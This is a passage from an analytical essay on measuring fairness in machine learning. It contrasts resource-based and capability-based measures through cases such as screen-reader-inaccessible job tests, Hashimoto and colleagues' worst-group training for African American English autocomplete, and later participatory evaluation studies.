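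Many blind people use screen readers, which turn the text on a page into speech or braille. If a test doesn't work with a screen reader, sending more copies won't help. Suppose a site sends 150 tests to 100 blind applicants and 100 tests to 100 sighted ones, but only one test in ten works with a screen reader. The blind applicants are better off if we count the tests sent, but they can use only 15 of them, while the sighted applicants can use all 100 of theirs.

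This is a thought experiment, and Lundgard gives no figures from an actual site, though he says that such tests typically don't work with screen readers. A supporter of resource measures could reply that a test a blind applicant can't use was never a resource for that applicant, so the site should count only usable tests. That would fix the count, but the site would have to learn what different applicants can do with the tests, which is the information capability theorists wanted it to collect.

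### Raising accuracy for the worst-served group

The second case is an actual experiment. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treated accuracy as a resource and applied Rawls's difference principle to it. They tried to minimise the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error. The two aims can favour different models:

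| | Error for the majority (90% of users) | Error for the minority (10%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Second model | 13% | 20% | 13.7% |

An engineer who looks at the average will choose the first model. One who looks at the worst-served group will choose the second.

Hashimoto and colleagues also worried that badly served users would leave. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and the share who leave each month equals their group's error rate. A group with 10 percent error will settle at 10,000 users, and a group with 40 percent error at 2,500. Engineers who retrain the model on the remaining users will have four times as much data from the first group, so the second group's error may rise further. In one of the researchers' simulations, two groups of equal size began with similarly high accuracy. With ordinary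 training, one group shrank by chance, and in most runs its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With the new method, accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

Many services don't know which group a user belongs to, so the researchers needed a method that works without this information. They trained the model to minimise the average of

(loss − *η*)², counted as zero when the loss is below *η*

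The loss is the penalty for a bad prediction, and *η* (eta) is a threshold. Each loss contributes the square of its excess over the threshold, or zero if it has none. With a threshold of 1.5, losses of 1, 2 and 5 contribute 0, 0.25 and 12.25, so training concentrates on the users with the worst results. If every group makes up at least a known minimum share of users, a formula based on the average of these contributions gives an upper limit on the worst-served group's loss. Lowering this limit therefore protects that group, whoever is in it.

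The limit can be loose, because large losses may come from noisy or malicious data rather than a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and university admissions. The missing labels also weaken Lundgard's "Yes" for machine learning on publicity. Researchers can compare accuracy between groups on a labelled test set, but nobody can check how well the worst-served group is doing on a live service without labels.

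### Whom the study asked

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete, which suggests the next word as someone types. They used 366,361 tweets in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. Their models predicted each word only from the one before it, which is very crude by today's standards. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each copied out ten tweets in one of the two varieties with the help of a model. They then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

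The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate how the numbers of users would change. When AAE was the minority variety, the new method raised AAE users' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share who would stay from 70 to 85 percent. Both figures fell slightly for users of standard English. Workers' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so their satisfaction didn't quite match the loss the model was trained to reduce.

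Lundgard objects that the study did not recruit identified speakers of AAE. It assigned workers to a variety without asking about their background. He concludes that the study can't show whether AAE speakers want more accurate suggestions. Some might, since phones often mark AAE words as misspelled. Others might find it insulting or stereotyping for a phone to suggest those words. That harm is closer to the stigma that Anderson says resources can't remedy than to a shortage.

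He is right about the participants. But the study did measure satisfaction and willingness to stay, which are closer than accuracy to what users want, so part of the problem was whom the researchers asked.

Sandoval and colleagues have since asked 104 Black Americans familiar with AAE which language option they would prefer in each of seven situations. Participants could choose mainstream English, AAE, automatic detection, a switch between the two varieties, or no preference. Most wanted mainstream English or the switch. They favoured mainstream English for email but were more open to automatic detection in text messages. *Finding A Voice (2025)* reports that chatbots writing in AAE did no better than those writing in standard English, even among AAE speakers, though people preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Its participants were judging other people's conversations,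 which may have affected their answers.

Neither study tested Hashimoto's system, but both support Lundgard's suspicion that more AAE isn't always an improvement. A system could predict AAE very accurately and still annoy a user who wanted mainstream English in a work email.

### One number or a means to an end

Lundgard's examples could fail because they use a single number or because they measure a means. In his own table, every measure of a means is insensitive and every measure of an end is sensitive. Whether a measure can be one number makes no such difference, because welfare can be one number and he counts it as sensitive. The table records his judgements, so it can't settle the question, but the hiring case supports the same conclusion:

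| What the job site measures | Values | Shows the screen-reader problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests sent to blind applicants | 1 | No |
| Tests sent, jobs advertised and minutes allowed | 3 | No |
| Share of blind applicants able to finish a test | 1 | Yes |

A single measure closer to the end goal helps here, but adding more measures of means doesn't. Lundgard mentions a similar problem with face recognition. Making it more accurate for a minority could leave its members worse off if the police use it to watch them, and measuring accuracy in several ways would be no more likely to reveal this harm than measuring it in one.

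A single number can also mislead when a system helps people in one way and harms them in another. If a user rates a system's suggestions 5 in text messages and 1 in email, the average of 3 doesn't show that she only needs to turn them off in email. Averages across people have the same problem. Sandoval and colleagues asked 228 Black Americans to judge texts, most of them written by language models. On average, participants disagreed that most of the models' African American English was mocking, but some texts drew the strongest possible agreement.

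### Five steps and an average

Lundgard proposes a process for building a measure with the people affected, adapted from work by Colleen Murphy and Paolo Gardoni:

1. Choose the capabilities that matter for the system, together with the people it affects.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, such as counts, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1. This step is optional, since some testimony is more useful left as it is.
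4. Combine the indicators, for example by averaging them.
5. Redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

For a job site, the capabilities might include finishing a test and reaching a human recruiter. For autocomplete, they might include enjoying a conversation and changing or rejecting the suggestions.

If the designers convert everything to numbers and take an average, they are back to a single number, with equal weights that nobody has argued for. Suppose they get these results:

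| | Enjoys using it | Can change suggestions | Feels respected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Other users | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With a baseline of 0.6, both groups pass, although the AAE speakers feel insulted.

Lundgard answers that the average wouldn't reduce to any one of its indicators or give any of them priority. That distinguishes it from accuracy, but weighting the indicators equally is still a choice about priorities. The same is true of the HDI, which Lundgard cites as a successful use of the capability approach. His better answer is that the people affected should decide how to combine the data. They could then argue for unequal weights or refuse to average at all.

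The simplest fix is to leave out the fourth step and apply the baseline to each capability separately, as Nussbaum does with her minimum levels. The AAE speakers would then fall below the baseline for respect, and the designers would know what to change.

Lundgard admits that agreement may be slow and expensive to reach, and that people may undervalue capabilities they have never had. Powerful institutions can also reduce participation to a formality. He replies that the machine learning field has enough money to pay for a proper process, and that even a failed attempt to agree would show what people care about. The first reply is persuasive for a large company but less so for a charity building a small tool.

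### What researchers have done since

Some newer measures cover many aspects of life but still produce a single number. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, including health, relationships and faith. It combines the seven scores using a geometric mean, as UNDP does with the three scores in the HDI. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 28 models tested, scoring 72 out of 100 overall but only 43 for faith. Without faith, its overall score would have been 78.

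The test's makers chose its dimensions, scored multiple-choice questions against an answer key, and had other AI models judge the free-text answers. The test therefore measures the quality of advice, which is a means to well-being, but not whether anyone who took the advice lived better.

Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, instead watched 12 people use ChatGPT, Google Search and Layla's Got You, a chatbot with fixed replies, to answer questions about reproductive health. This is a mixed measure in practice. Participants assessed each tool for particular capabilities and talked about using it. The researchers then coded the transcripts, matched them to items on Nussbaum's list and kept the results as separate profiles.

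The same feature often helped one person and hindered another. Google's list of sources let some participants check what they read but gave others too much to get through. ChatGPT's answers were easier to act on, but some people stopped checking them. One said that "because it's given to me so confidently, I do trust it".

Layla's Got You came last on two capabilities, because most of its users got neither verified information nor advice they could act on. Google was better for verifying information and ChatGPT for getting usable advice, so neither was better on both. Layla might not rank last if other capabilities were counted, because some participants found its design especially welcoming. These profiles would help a designer more than a buyer who wanted to know which tool was best. They are also hard to check, because an outsider reading the quotations might match them to different capabilities.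 The researchers, not the users, chose Nussbaum's list of capabilities, although their framework would allow a list made with the community.

Research on AAE now involves its speakers more directly. For *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)*, three native speakers on the research team checked 2,000 examples based on tweets from the collection Hashimoto's team used. They also compared a model's ordinary output with output adjusted to reduce dialect bias, without knowing which was which. A Black community board in Seattle commented on the survey for *This Wasn't Made for Me (2026)*, which adds users' experiences and feelings to the evaluation of speech recognition. Error rates alone don't measure all of the harm. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English (2026)* cites earlier findings that recognition errors make African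 Americans feel "othered" and lead them to change how they speak.

Luo and colleagues went furthest in letting people choose the measure. They asked 18 people without AI training to define fairness for a credit-rating model and helped them turn their ideas into tests. The participants produced 47 criteria. Accuracy and approval rates don't cover 18 of these, which concerned how the model reached its decisions, such as whether it used an applicant's gender or telephone.

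None of the participants averaged metrics, although the software let them weight each one. Six combined metrics into a single criterion and always required the model to pass every part. For example, one participant required that changing an applicant's gender never change the prediction and that men and women be rated good credit risks equally often. Eight specified how many of their criteria the model had to pass, and two of those eight required it to pass them all.

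If a model must pass every test, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. But this requirement doesn't rank two models that both fail, and it can be impossible to meet. In the loan example, the model approves 90 percent of the people who would repay and 10 percent of those who wouldn't, in both groups. Because the groups repay at different rates, their overall approval rates must differ. No model could equalise all three approval rates across the groups unless it approved people who would repay and people who wouldn't equally often, which would make it useless to the bank. The bank would also have to decide whose criteria to apply, because the participants had each written their own.
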